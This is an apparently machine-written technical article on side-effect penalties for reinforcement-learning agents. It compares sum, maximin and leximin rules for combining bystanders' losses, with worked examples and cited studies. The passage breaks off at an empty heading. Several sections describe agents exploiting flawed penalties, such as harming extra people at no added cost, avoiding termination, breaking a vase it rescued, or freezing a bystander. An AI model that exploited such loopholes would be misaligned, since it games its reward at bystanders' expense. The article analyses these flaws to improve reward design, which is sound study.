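# Worst-off fixation and leveling down in maximin and leximin side-effect penalties

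## How an agent is penalized for harming bystanders

A side-effect penalty reduces an artificial agent's reward when its actions cause harm outside its task. If the harm falls on several people, the designer needs a rule for combining their losses into a single number or ranking. The simplest rule adds the losses up. Another, which economists and philosophers call maximin, counts only the largest loss. Leximin refines maximin by comparing the next-largest losses, and so on down, whenever two courses of action tie. Switching from adding losses to counting only the largest can be as small a change in code as replacing "sum" with "max", but it can determine whether an agent inconveniences one person badly or everyone on a street a little less badly.

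Bystanders bear these losses. They are the people or other agents whom the agent's actions affect, apart from whoever gave it the task, and they need not use the system or even know about it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that serve a single user. Other people become involved with such assistants when, for example, their speech reaches a device in a shared room or a user's files contain information about them.

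### Rewards, policies and side effects

Most work on these penalties uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest numerical score. At each step the agent is in some state of its surroundings, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, which is a number that the designer's reward function assigns to that step. A policy is a mapping from states to actions: it fixes what the agent does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the total reward that the agent can expect from there on:

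V(s) = E[r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at future steps, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below one, that makes later rewards count for less. Training is a search for the policy with the highest value.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot chef in a dormitory kitchen that several students share. Suppose the robot's reward is −1 for every action until the meal is ready. The best policy is then the quickest one. Closing the fridge takes an extra action, so the robot leaves the door open and the remaining food spoils. The spoiled food is a side effect, a change that the agent causes but its task did not require, and the reward includes no penalty for it.

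*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) tests this case in a small simulated kitchen. With the plain reward, the agent left the fridge open and the next cook could not finish. When the reward also included the next cook's expected future reward, the agent took one extra step to close the door. A second scenario involved peanuts and a next cook who, unlike the agent, was allergic to them. An agent that planned only for its own later use of the kitchen took one step to clean, which still left the allergic cook unable to work. An agent that used the cook's value function took two steps to disinfect the room. Whether an action does harm, and how much, depends on whose value function the designer uses.

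### Baseline and loss

A loss is measured against a baseline, such as the state before the agent acted. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), methods for avoiding side effects often use as their baseline a scenario in which the agent takes no action, and penalize departures from it.

The choice is less innocent than it looks. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in toy environments, and two of them produced perverse behavior:

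- With the starting state as baseline, an agent crossing a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. Eating the dish would have been an irreversible change from the starting state, and the penalty did not depend on who caused the change.
- With a baseline in which the agent had done nothing from the outset, an agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from the belt and then put the vase back to break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so breaking it brought the world back to the baseline.
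- With stepwise inaction, the comparison is between the agent's latest action and doing nothing at that one step. This removed both incentives. It has a cost, though: to catch delayed harm, the designer must project the future forward from both points.

The penalty for harming people, like the penalty for breaking vases, depends on the baseline used for comparison. If a resident's bus was going to be late anyway, the delay counts as a loss compared with the world an hour ago, but not compared with a world in which the robot stayed at home.

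Given a baseline, let Vᵢ be the value function of bystander i, so that Vᵢ of a state is the future reward that this person can expect from it. The loss of bystander i is then

ℓᵢ = max(0, Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(outcome))

The loss is how much lower the bystander's expected future value is than under the baseline, with a minimum of zero. Krakovna and colleagues apply the same cutoff to how easily the agent itself could still reach various states. In the 2022 kitchen paper, Alamdari and colleagues build the cutoff into a reward, using a formula that gives the agent the bystander's value at the start or at the end, whichever is smaller. This reward equals the starting value minus the loss, so maximizing it is equivalent to minimizing the loss.

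The cutoff stops an agent from offsetting one person's harm with another person's gain. If an action leaves Ana five units better off and Ben five units worse off, the changes sum to zero, but Ana's loss is 0 and Ben's is 5. The agent can still offset a harm to one person with a benefit to that same person. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the kitchen paper, warns that the agent's best course may still be to cause harm and then do just enough good to make up for it.

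These penalties assume that the designer knows what each bystander values. In practice the agent has to guess, so Alamdari and colleagues let it average over several possible value functions, weighted by their probability. They concede that a wrong set of guesses can lead to harmful behavior.

The list of all bystanders' losses under one course of action is the loss vector, (ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ). A side-effect penalty then changes what the agent maximizes:

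penalized reward = task reward − λ · A(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ)

The function A combines the losses into one number, the aggregate loss. The penalty weight λ sets how much task reward each unit of aggregate loss cancels. If λ is 2, an aggregate loss of 10 cancels 20 units of reward.

Krakovna and colleagues use two cases to explain why they subtract a penalty instead of forbidding harm. An agent in a hurry can walk around a vase and lose only a few seconds, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible change would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it. With a suitable λ, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved but not the value of the omelette. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this form. It takes the outcome of an action and subtracts a weight times the action's harm rate relative to a reference action, and it gives surgery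 on early-stage patients as an example of where harm matters.

λ can also be too large. In a simulated workshop, Alamdari and colleagues gradually raised the weight on a second worker's future reward. At low weights the agent returned a shared key on its way out, which cost it almost nothing and helped the second worker a great deal. At high weights it hauled materials for the second worker, and the average reward of the two went down. Their formula paid for help as well as charging for harm, so a pure penalty would not produce the hauling. It could still produce detours that cost more than the harm they avoid.

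### Losses without malice

An assistant can unintentionally harm bystanders by doing its job well for someone else. For example, a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for the rest of the team to coordinate their work. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give this example in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, and built a set of simulated environments, Disempower-Grid, to find out how often such harm occurs.

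Each environment is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander walk toward their own goals, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives. The assistant learns to help the user. Yang and colleagues recorded how many goals the user and bystander each reached, but they defined harm to the bystander by the bystander's empowerment, a measure of control. Empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions and their state three steps later. It is zero when every move leads to the same square and high when the person can reach many squares by choosing different moves.

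Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and work toward it. Neither objective included the bystander. They then compared the bystander's empowerment beside the trained assistant with its empowerment beside a reference assistant that moved at random. If the trained assistant left the bystander with less, they counted the environment as a case of disempowerment. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and found disempowerment in 27 to 96 percent of them, depending on ability and objective.

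| What the assistant could do | Trained for the user's empowerment | Trained for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the gap in the lower rows comes from the assistant's learned objective for the user. The gap in the upper two rows could be due to chance. The 96 percent figure is for assistants that froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. One assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

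These percentages need careful reading because they count every drop in empowerment, however small, in very small worlds where the bystander never adapts. Some also depend on the baseline. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a bystander from a corner by accident, so an assistant that leaves the box alone appears to cause a loss by comparison. Against a baseline of doing nothing, leaving the box alone causes no loss. The effect still exists despite these reservations, since many of the assistants left the bystander with less control even though they had no reward for hurting anybody.

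Agents built on language models cause similar accidents. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated shop a second customer with the same name and zip code as the one asking for help. When the lookup returned the second customer first, agents changed the wrong person's account in about a quarter of conversations. These were older models; the newest ones did much better in a related test, in which a search result showed that a second record existed. When the lookup also checked the street address, agents completed nearly as many tasks as they had before the second customer was added.

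Completing a task is weak evidence that an agent did no harm. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), strong coding agents completed 95 percent of 150 tasks, but only 37 percent without a specific piece of damage, such as emptying a file that the user never asked them to touch. The tasks came from a search for requests on which other agents had already done such damage, so the 37 percent is not an estimate for everyday work. The victim was also often the user rather than a bystander.

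Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy, an assistant that maximizes the plain sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They ran it on 106 layouts in which the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of them and made no significant difference in the others, and the user's reward fell. With one bystander, the designer only has to decide how much the bystander counts against the user, which λ sets in a penalized reward. The designer needs to choose an aggregation rule only when there are two or more bystanders, because the sum and the maximum of a loss vector with one entry are the same.

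### The sum, maximin and leximin rules

For two or more bystanders the three rules are as follows.

- Sum rule: the penalty is the total of all losses.
- Maximin rule: the penalty is the largest single loss, and the best action is the one whose largest loss is smallest.
- Leximin rule: compare the largest losses first, on a tie the second largest, and so on.

"Maximin" is short for maximizing the minimum. The name comes from a setting in which people have levels of welfare and more is better, so it can sound backwards for a rule about largest losses. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for judging social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. In *Rawls versus Bentham* (1974), the economist Amartya Sen compared this idea with Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, using the example of a cake to be divided among n people. The utilitarian rule picks the division with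 the highest sum of welfare, while the maximin rule picks the one in which the worst-off person has the most. The lexicographic version of maximin, now usually called leximin, breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off person, and so on upward. In 2021, Alamdari and colleagues applied the maximin rule from Sen's paper to reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on whoever would end up worst off.

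Sen observed that the utilitarian rule uses only differences in welfare, while maximin uses only levels, giving priority to the worst-off person regardless of who gains or loses most. A maximin penalty on losses, however, uses differences from a baseline. The "worst-off" bystander is then the one who loses the most, even if that person has the highest welfare of anyone affected. For example, a rich resident who loses 10 units takes priority over a poor one who loses 9.

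All three rules also assume that one person's loss can be compared with another's. Alamdari and colleagues list this as a limit of their method, since different agents may earn rewards on very different scales. If the designer records one bystander's losses in minutes and another's in seconds, the second bystander's loss will nearly always be the largest number, and a maximin penalty will then depend on that loss alone.

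### Three routes past five residents

To compare the rules, suppose a delivery robot has to bring a parcel down a street where five residents, A to E, are leaving home. It can take any of three routes, each of which delays some of the residents. A resident's loss is their delay in minutes, compared with a baseline in which the robot stays at its depot. The parcel arrives at the same time by every route, so the task reward is equal and only the penalty can differ.

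Robots of this kind have gotten in people's way. ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) that several Coco robots rerouted at once as they left their station on August 31, 2026, and clustered on a sidewalk.

| Route | Delays of residents A, B, C, D, E (minutes) | Total | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | 10 |
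| Route 2 | (9, 9, 9, 9, 9) | 45 | 9 |
| Route 3 | (10, 8, 8, 8, 8) | 42 | 10 |

Each row lists the residents in the same order, so resident A waits ten minutes under both Route 1 and Route 3. The example treats every minute as the same loss of value for everyone. On a real street, a ten-minute wait might make one resident miss a train while another loses nothing, and the designer would have to include that difference in the value functions before applying any of the three rules.

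## Writing a maximin penalty into the reward

The maximin rule fits into one line, but a designer who writes it into a reward function must decide several things that the line leaves open, such as whether to compare people's losses or the values they end up with. The literature on side effects contains one explicit formula, Equation 5 of the 2021 preprint by Alamdari and colleagues. It defines the agent's reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a:

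- If s′ is not terminal: r_min = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′)
- If s′ is terminal: r_min = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · minᵢ [αᵢ · V̄ᵢ(s′)]

The agent cannot leave a terminal state and receives no further reward there. The agent's task reward is r₁, γ is the discount factor, and V̄ᵢ is the probability-weighted average of the agent's guesses about person i's value function. The designer weights each person i by a "caring coefficient" αᵢ. The agent receives only its task reward until it reaches a terminal state, when it also receives the smallest weighted value in the group. If the final state is worth −12 to one person and −20 to another, and all coefficients are 1, the added reward is −20 before discounting.

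The formula appeared in print only once. In the 2022 conference version, Alamdari and colleagues dropped the equation but kept a sentence suggesting a reward based on whoever would be worst off. Their 2024 paper repeats the suggestion and lists it beside the generalized Gini rule, which gives larger coefficients to people with lower expected values. None of the three papers describes an experiment with the maximin formula, so readers have to work out its behavior from the algebra.

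### Levels or losses

Equation 5 compares levels, the values that people end up with. A maximin side-effect penalty compares losses from a baseline, and these can give opposite answers. Suppose Ana's value is 100 and Ben's is 5. One action lowers Ana's value to 90, and the other lowers Ben's to 4. The agent should hurt Ana if it compares levels, because the worst-off person then has 5 instead of 4, but it should hurt Ben if it compares losses, because he loses only 1 and Ana would lose 10.

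Economists face the same choice in claims problems, where an estate is too small to pay every claim in full. Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems*, work through an example with an estate of 100 and claims of 10, 50 and 70. If a claim stands for a bystander's value under the baseline and an award for the bystander's value afterwards, the unpaid part of the claim is the loss.

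| Division rule | Awards | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal awards, up to each claim | 10, 45, 45 | 0, 5, 25 |
| Proportional to claims | 7.7, 38.5, 53.8 | 2.3, 11.5, 16.2 |
| Equal losses, down to an award of zero | 0, 40, 60 | 10, 10, 10 |

The losses total 30 in every row, so the sum rule ranks them equally. As Bandyopadhyay and colleagues note, leximin ranks the equal-awards rule best of all division rules when applied to awards, and the equal-losses rule best when applied to losses. The person with the smallest claim gets their full claim under the equal-awards rule and nothing under the equal-losses rule. The instruction "protect the worst-off" is therefore incomplete until the designer specifies whether awards, losses or something else determines who is worst off.

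The argument for using levels is that a small loss can matter more to someone who has little, and a penalty on losses will send the robot past Ben's door whenever that saves Ana a slightly larger inconvenience. But levels fit poorly with the purpose of a side-effect penalty. If a third bystander has a value of 2 whatever the agent does, the minimum stays at 2 as long as nobody else falls below it, so the agent can take Ana from 100 to 3 without penalty. A reward on levels also rewards the agent for raising the worst-off person even by harming someone else, so a delivery robot would have a reason to redistribute between people. Levels also depend on where each person's scale starts. Adding 50 to every value in Ben's value function leaves his losses unchanged, but he may no longer be the worst-off. Losses still require a common unit across people, but not a common zero.

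A designer can end up with levels by accident. The cutoff that Alamdari and colleagues use against harm, which pays the agent the lower of a person's starting and final values, ranks outcomes by total loss when the payments are added up. Inside a minimum it does not, because the starting values no longer cancel. If the agent hurts Ana, the capped values are 90 and 5, and the minimum is 5. If it hurts Ben, they are 100 and 4, and the minimum is 4. This is the ranking by levels again. To rank by losses, the designer has to subtract each person's starting value before taking the minimum, which gives −10 for hurting Ana and −1 for hurting Ben. The smallest of these negative numbers is minus the largest loss, so the reward becomes:

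penalized reward = task reward − λ · maxᵢ ℓᵢ

### The worst-off person and the worst guess about a person

The preprint contains another formula with a minimum, Equation 2 (Equation 3 in the later papers), which is easy to confuse with Equation 5. Equation 5 averages the guesses about each person and then takes the minimum across people. Equation 2 skips the averaging and rewards the agent according to the least favorable value function among all those with a probability above zero.

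Suppose a robot can leave its trolley in a hallway or in a yard. In the hallway, Ana's value is certain to be 6. There is a one-in-ten chance that Ben uses a wheelchair and cannot get past, in which case his value is 0. Otherwise it is 10, so his expected value is 9. In the yard, both are certain to have a value of 3. Under Equation 5, the robot compares a minimum of 6 in the hallway with 3 in the yard, so it uses the hallway. Under Equation 2, it compares 0 with 3, so it uses the yard.

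Alamdari and colleagues suggest the worst-case formula for avoiding rare disasters, and the wheelchair example shows its appeal. But the formula gives a one-in-a-million guess as much weight as a near certainty, so the outcome depends on which guesses the designer puts on the list. If a statistical model supplies the guesses and never assigns a probability of exactly zero, the agent must plan around the strangest value function the model can represent.

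The formulas are the same when the list contains exactly one value function per person and the coefficients are equal. The preprint allows this reading, and the reading explains why an agent trained with Equation 2 in the doll-placement experiment served the person farthest away. A designer who wants protection against both kinds of bad case can take the minimum over people and guesses together, but this makes the agent even more cautious.

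### Caring coefficients inside a minimum

When an agent adds up weighted values, a larger coefficient gives a person more protection. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with three agents who walk to the same exit. One of them owns a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 whenever somebody crosses it. With a coefficient of 0 for the owner, the acting agent walked through the garden. With a coefficient of 1, it walked around it. With a coefficient of 10, it built a fence, which lowered its reward by 50 and forced the third agent to take the longer path. Without the fence, a single crossing by the third agent would have lowered the acting agent's reward by 200.

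Inside a minimum, the same coefficients can have the reverse effect. Suppose two people have values of 4 and 5. If both coefficients are 1, the minimum is 4, so the agent gains by helping the first person. If the designer doubles the first person's coefficient to show more concern for them, the weighted values become 8 and 5. The minimum is now 5, so the agent helps the second person instead.

The effect on what people receive is just as perverse. If the agent divides nine units of value between the two people, it maximizes the minimum weighted value by making the weighted values equal. With equal coefficients, each person receives 4.5. With coefficients of 2 and 1, the first person, whom the designer meant to favor, receives 3 and the second receives 6, since 2 × 3 = 1 × 6.

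Negative values reverse the effect of the coefficients. If the values are −4 and −5, the second person is worst off. Doubling the first coefficient gives −8 and −5, so the agent attends to the first person instead, as the designer intended. Most rewards in the paper's gridworlds are −1 per step, so the coefficients would work as their name suggests. A designer who tested Equation 5 in such a world and then used it with positive rewards would get the opposite behavior.

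Setting one person's coefficient to zero is even worse. In a sum, this would only remove that person from consideration, but in a minimum over positive values, it makes their entry 0. The minimum is then 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent ignores everyone.

Work on fair division avoids the problem for benefits by dividing value by weight. Teh (2026), in *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna*, studies how people with unequal entitlements can share desirable items and burdensome tasks. The paper's weighted maximin share compares value per unit of entitlement, so someone with twice the entitlement needs twice the value to count as equally well off. Dividing by weight causes a different problem when people share burdens. Viswanathan and Zick (2023), in *Weighted Notions of Fairness with Binary Supermodular Chores*, assign chores by weighted leximin. They define each person's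 utility as minus the burden of their chores divided by their weight, so a larger weight means more chores. This is appropriate if the weight represents capacity to work, but not if it represents a claim to protection.

The table shows how an agent divides nine units under each convention when the first person has weight 2 and the second has weight 1.

| Quantity inside the minimum | What the agent divides | First person's share | Second person's share |
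|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × value | Nine units of benefit | 3 | 6 |
| Value ÷ weight | Nine units of benefit | 6 | 3 |
| −(Weight × loss) | Nine units of loss | 3 | 6 |
| −(Loss ÷ weight) | Nine units of loss | 6 | 3 |

A penalty on losses should therefore multiply each person's loss by their coefficient. Losses are never negative, so the sign cannot flip from one environment to the next, and a coefficient of zero removes only that person from the penalty, as it does in a sum. This is a practical reason to prefer losses to levels, in addition to the moral ones. However, Alamdari and colleagues also consider using the coefficients to put people's rewards on a common scale, so a coefficient of 2 could mean either that a person's units are twice as large or that the person matters twice as much. It is safer to convert the units in the value functions first and use the coefficients only for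 priority.

### Whether the agent counts itself

Equation 5 takes its minimum over all agents, including the acting agent, which is agent 1. An appendix to the preprint confirms that the companion formula, which sums the values, also includes the acting agent's own future value. If every coefficient except the one on that value is zero and there is no discounting, the formula reduces to a method that Krakovna and colleagues published in 2020, in which an agent protects only its own ability to do future tasks.

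In a sum, the agent's own value is one term among many. In a minimum it can displace everyone else's. A further experiment by Alamdari and colleagues supplies numbers for this. Two agents work at the same time in a workshop with a single key, and each needs the key to build a box. As the weight on the second agent's reward rose, the acting agent went through three behaviors:

| What the acting agent does | Its own reward | Second agent's reward | Smaller of the two |
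|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −123 |
| Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −33 |
| Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −33 |

The experiment used a weighted sum, but we can apply a minimum to the same rewards. Suppose the acting agent maximizes its own reward plus λ times the smaller of the two agents' rewards. Going first and returning the key scores −25 − 33λ, and letting the other agent go first scores −33 − 33λ. The acting agent never steps aside, however large λ is, because it would then become the worst-off agent itself and the minimum would still be −33. If the minimum covers only bystanders, stepping aside scores −33 − 25λ, which is better than going first once λ exceeds 1.

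For a penalty on harm to bystanders, the minimum should start at agent 2. Setting α₁ to zero does not achieve this, because α₁ also multiplies the task reward, so the agent would get no reward for doing the task.

### Lotteries over who loses

Suppose an action will make either Ana or Ben lose 10 units, and a fair coin decides which. Each has an expected loss of 5, so the largest expected loss is 5. But one of them always loses 10, so the expected largest loss is 10. A maximin penalty could use either quantity. In terms of values rather than losses, the choice is between the minimum of the expectations and the expectation of the minimum.

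| Action | Losses of Ana and Ben | Largest expected loss | Expected largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 5 | 10 |
| Always burden Ana | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Burden both | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |

Neither measure is satisfactory in every case. The largest expected loss ranks the coin toss above burdening both people, even though the toss always leaves one of them with a loss of 10. The expected largest loss is the same whether we toss the coin or burden Ana every time, so it ignores the even chance the toss gives her of avoiding the loss.

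In *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) study the two measures for placing a facility, where each person's cost is their distance from it. In their example, two people live two units apart and a coin toss decides whose home gets the facility. Each person's expected cost is 1, but one of them always ends up with a cost of 2. Placing the facility at the midpoint would give each of them a cost of 1 for certain. The two options therefore have the same largest expected cost, but the coin toss has twice the expected largest cost. By Jensen's inequality, the expected largest cost is never lower than the largest expected cost.

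Barak and Talgam-Cohen argue for also using the largest expected cost, partly because people in their model already judge a lottery by their own expected cost. Lotteries also help to get honest reports. On a line, a mechanism that picks the leftmost or rightmost reported location with equal probability gives nobody a reason to lie and minimizes the largest expected cost. By contrast, no mechanism that keeps people honest can guarantee an expected largest cost below 1.5 times the optimum. This matters for an agent that asks residents how much they would lose from a delay, but much less for one whose designer estimates those losses independently.

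Researchers in reinforcement learning disagree about the same choice. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) compare a policy that randomly gives one of two users a reward of 1 and the other 0 with a policy that reliably gives each slightly less than 0.5. They favor the reliable policy because the random one is fair on average but unfair in every episode, and they therefore maximize expected welfare. Their example uses the geometric mean of rewards, but using the minimum gives the same figures.

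Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*. They hold that only the welfare of expected returns can guarantee fairness, because fair welfare functions are nonlinear. Nonlinearity explains why this objective differs from expected welfare, but it does not show which of them is fair. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise defines minimum welfare as the smallest expected return of any agent.

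Equation 5 uses both the expectation of the minimum and the minimum of expectations. The agent maximizes its expected reward, and the minimum is part of the reward at the terminal state, so the formula uses the expectation of the minimum for chance events before that state. For later chance events, it uses the minimum of expectations, because each value function already averages over the future. The penalty can therefore differ even when two residents, Ana and Ben, face the same odds. If a robot tosses a coin to decide which of them to block, its expected penalty is 10. If it finishes its run and leaves a single key that either is equally likely to find first, and the other then loses 10, the penalty is 5.

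In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) examined how social choices depend on whether one judges welfare before or after uncertainty is resolved. One theorem shows that only utilitarian rules satisfy both a linearity condition and Pareto optimality. The sum rule avoids the timing problem because the expected total loss always equals the sum of the expected losses.

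For a single event that cannot be made up to the loser, the expected largest loss seems the better measure, with a preference for even odds as a tie-breaker. If a robot passes the same two residents every day, the designer can shrink the gap by adding up each person's losses over a long period before comparing them. After 100 tosses, each resident has an expected total loss of 500, and the expected larger total is only about 540.

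### An agent that never finishes

Equation 5 adds the extra reward only at a terminal state, so an agent that expects this reward to be very negative has a reason never to finish. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.99, and finishing now would add an extra reward of −150. Finishing now gives a return of −1 − 0.99 × 150 = −149.5. Wandering forever gives only −100, because later rewards are discounted, so the agent does better by never finishing.

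Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this incentive in all three papers and prove that it disappears when there is no discounting (γ = 1), every task reward is negative, and some policy is certain to finish from any state. Their proof is by contradiction. If an optimal policy had some chance of running forever, its negative rewards would add up to minus infinity. A policy that is certain to finish has a finite value, so the first policy could not have been optimal.

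They state the result for the formula that averages value functions. The proof needs only a finite final reward term, so it also applies when the formula uses the minimum instead of the average, or penalizes the largest loss. It requires α₁ to be positive, because an agent that gives its own task reward no weight loses nothing by waiting. The incentive is more troublesome for losses than for levels. If everyone's value is positive, a final term based on levels rewards the agent for finishing, whereas a penalty on losses is at most zero.

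With discounting, the designer can spread the penalty over time. In the method that Krakovna and colleagues published in 2020, the agent receives a fraction 1 − γ of the extra reward at every step before the end and the full amount at the end. Applied to the largest loss with γ = 0.99, this method subtracts 1 percent of the penalty from the reward at each step before the end. An agent that stays in one state forever then receives the same total discounted penalty as one that finishes there, so it gains nothing by waiting.

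The final reward term also leaves out what happens to people while the agent is still working. Alamdari and colleagues assume that others act only after the agent has finished, which they consider a reasonable approximation for a household robot that works while the residents are out. A delivery robot that blocks a sidewalk for ten minutes and then clears it would incur no penalty. For agents that act at the same time as others, Alamdari and colleagues replace the final term with a weighted sum of everyone's rewards at each step, but they give no maximin version.

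To penalize the largest total loss, the agent has to keep a running total of each person's losses and take the maximum of the totals. Putting a maximum into that step-by-step reward would instead add up the largest loss at each step, which can exceed anyone's total. If Ana loses 1 unit on every odd step and Ben loses 1 on every even step, the largest loss at each step is 1, so the penalty over ten steps is 10, even though each of them has lost only 5.

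## Why further losses below the largest cost nothing

Suppose the designer has settled on losses, left the agent itself out of the comparison and subtracted λ times the largest loss from the task reward. Under Route 3, residents A to E lose 10, 8, 8, 8 and 8 minutes, so the largest loss is 10. If B's delay rises from 8 to 9.9, the largest loss is still 10. If the last four delays fall to zero, it is still 10. The penalty changes only when the largest loss changes, which we can write as a derivative:

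∂(max ℓ)/∂ℓᵢ = 1 if bystander i alone has the largest loss, and 0 if someone else's loss is larger

One more minute of delay therefore adds λ to the agent's penalty if it falls on A and nothing if it falls on B, C, D or E. Under the sum rule, it adds λ whoever is delayed. At a tie for the largest loss, the derivative does not exist because increasing one person's loss changes the penalty, but decreasing it does not. If A and B both lose 10, an extra minute for either of them adds λ, but sparing only one of them a minute leaves the penalty unchanged.

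The agent can raise everyone else's loss to match the largest one without increasing the penalty. With five residents and a largest loss of 10 minutes, the total loss can be anywhere from 10 to 50 minutes at the same penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues found a related fault, which they call magnitude insensitivity, in a penalty based on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. Any irreversible action received the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. A maximin penalty depends on how much the worst-hit person loses, but if each of the hundred vases belongs to a different person and the owners value them equally, breaking them all receives the same penalty as breaking one.

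Krakovna and colleagues tested how an agent behaves when every useful option carries the same penalty. In one gridworld, a box blocked the way to the goal. The agent could push it into a corner, where it would stay stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it aside. Both actions were irreversible, so both received a penalty of 1, and the agent took the short path. It did not take the longer, safer path at any of the eight penalty weights they tried, which ranged from 0.1 to 300. It did take that path when the penalty averaged the damage over all the states it could no longer reach as easily.

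### The unavoidable loser

A maximin penalty has the same defect whenever one bystander suffers the largest loss under every option. In a constructed example, Route 2 is closed and Route 3 now uses slightly less battery than Route 1, so the reward is 20.1 for Route 3 and 20 for Route 1. The penalty weight λ is 1.

| Route | Task reward | Delays of A to E | Score under maximin | Score under the sum rule |
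|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 20 | (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Route 3 | 20.1 | (10, 8, 8, 8, 8) | 20.1 − 10 = 10.1 | 20.1 − 42 = −21.9 |

The maximin agent takes Route 3 and adds 32 minutes of delay for 0.1 of reward. No resident gains anything, which brings the case close to the leveling-down objection. A leximin comparison would separate the two loss vectors by their second-largest entries, 0 and 8. The maximin agent would still prefer Route 3 if it lengthened A's wait, as long as the increase was less than 0.1 minutes.

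A larger λ makes no difference here. The scores are 20 − 10λ and 20.1 − 10λ, so Route 3 stays ahead by 0.1 at any λ. Under the sum rule, any λ above about 0.003 makes the robot take Route 1.

A resident can have an unavoidable loss even if the robot does not harm them. If the baseline is the state before the robot acted, a resident whose bus is running ten minutes late already has a loss of 10, and the robot can delay everybody else by up to ten minutes without increasing the penalty. Similarly, in the sushi test of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent could never return to the starting state, so the penalty stayed at its maximum and had no effect. This was harmless only because an agent without a penalty mostly left the sushi alone. A remains in the loss vector even if the baseline is the robot staying at its depot, because every open route delays A.

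The same problem arises in machine learning when researchers train one model to serve several groups, such as a diagnostic tool for several hospitals. A common method minimizes the highest error among the groups. Zhang, Bai and colleagues warn in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) that one group with very noisy data can dominate the maximum, so that training essentially overlooks the others.

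Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a small numerical example. A model must predict the outcomes of two groups with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6. In the first group the outcome is always 0.1. In the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the best guess has an average squared error of 0.25. Predicting 0.3 gives errors of 0.04 for the first group and 0.29 for the second, and predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. The worst-group method selects 0.6, which lowers the second group's error by 0.03 but makes the first group's about six times as large.

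### Harm becomes cheaper in bulk

The ceiling also matters when every loss is avoidable. In a second constructed example, an agent can harm any number of people. Harming each person adds 3 to the task reward and causes that person a loss of 5, and λ is again 1.

| People harmed | Task reward | Score under maximin | Score under the sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 − 5 = +1 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
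| 5 | 15 | 15 − 5 = +10 | 15 − 25 = −10 |

Under maximin, harming the first person adds 5 to the penalty, and harming each further person adds nothing. Each victim also adds 3 to the reward, so the agent loses 2 by harming one person but gains 1 by harming two and 10 by harming five. The sum rule deters the agent however many people it could harm, because each victim adds 5 to the penalty and only 3 to the reward. A designer who tests the maximin agent with a single bystander will see it behave well and won't discover that it would harm two or more.

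How many losses go unpenalized depends on how often the designer applies the penalty. Suppose the reward of 3 comes from a delivery, the robot can make five deliveries a day, and each causes a different resident a loss of 5. If the designer penalizes each delivery separately, each scores −2 and the robot makes none. If the designer adds up each resident's losses over the day and penalizes only the largest total, the five deliveries together score +10. Longer periods even out the totals of residents who take turns losing, but they also let the robot harm more people without increasing the penalty. Penalizing each delivery separately works here only because each delivery harms one person, so the penalties add up to the same total as under the sum rule.

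### Raising the penalty weight

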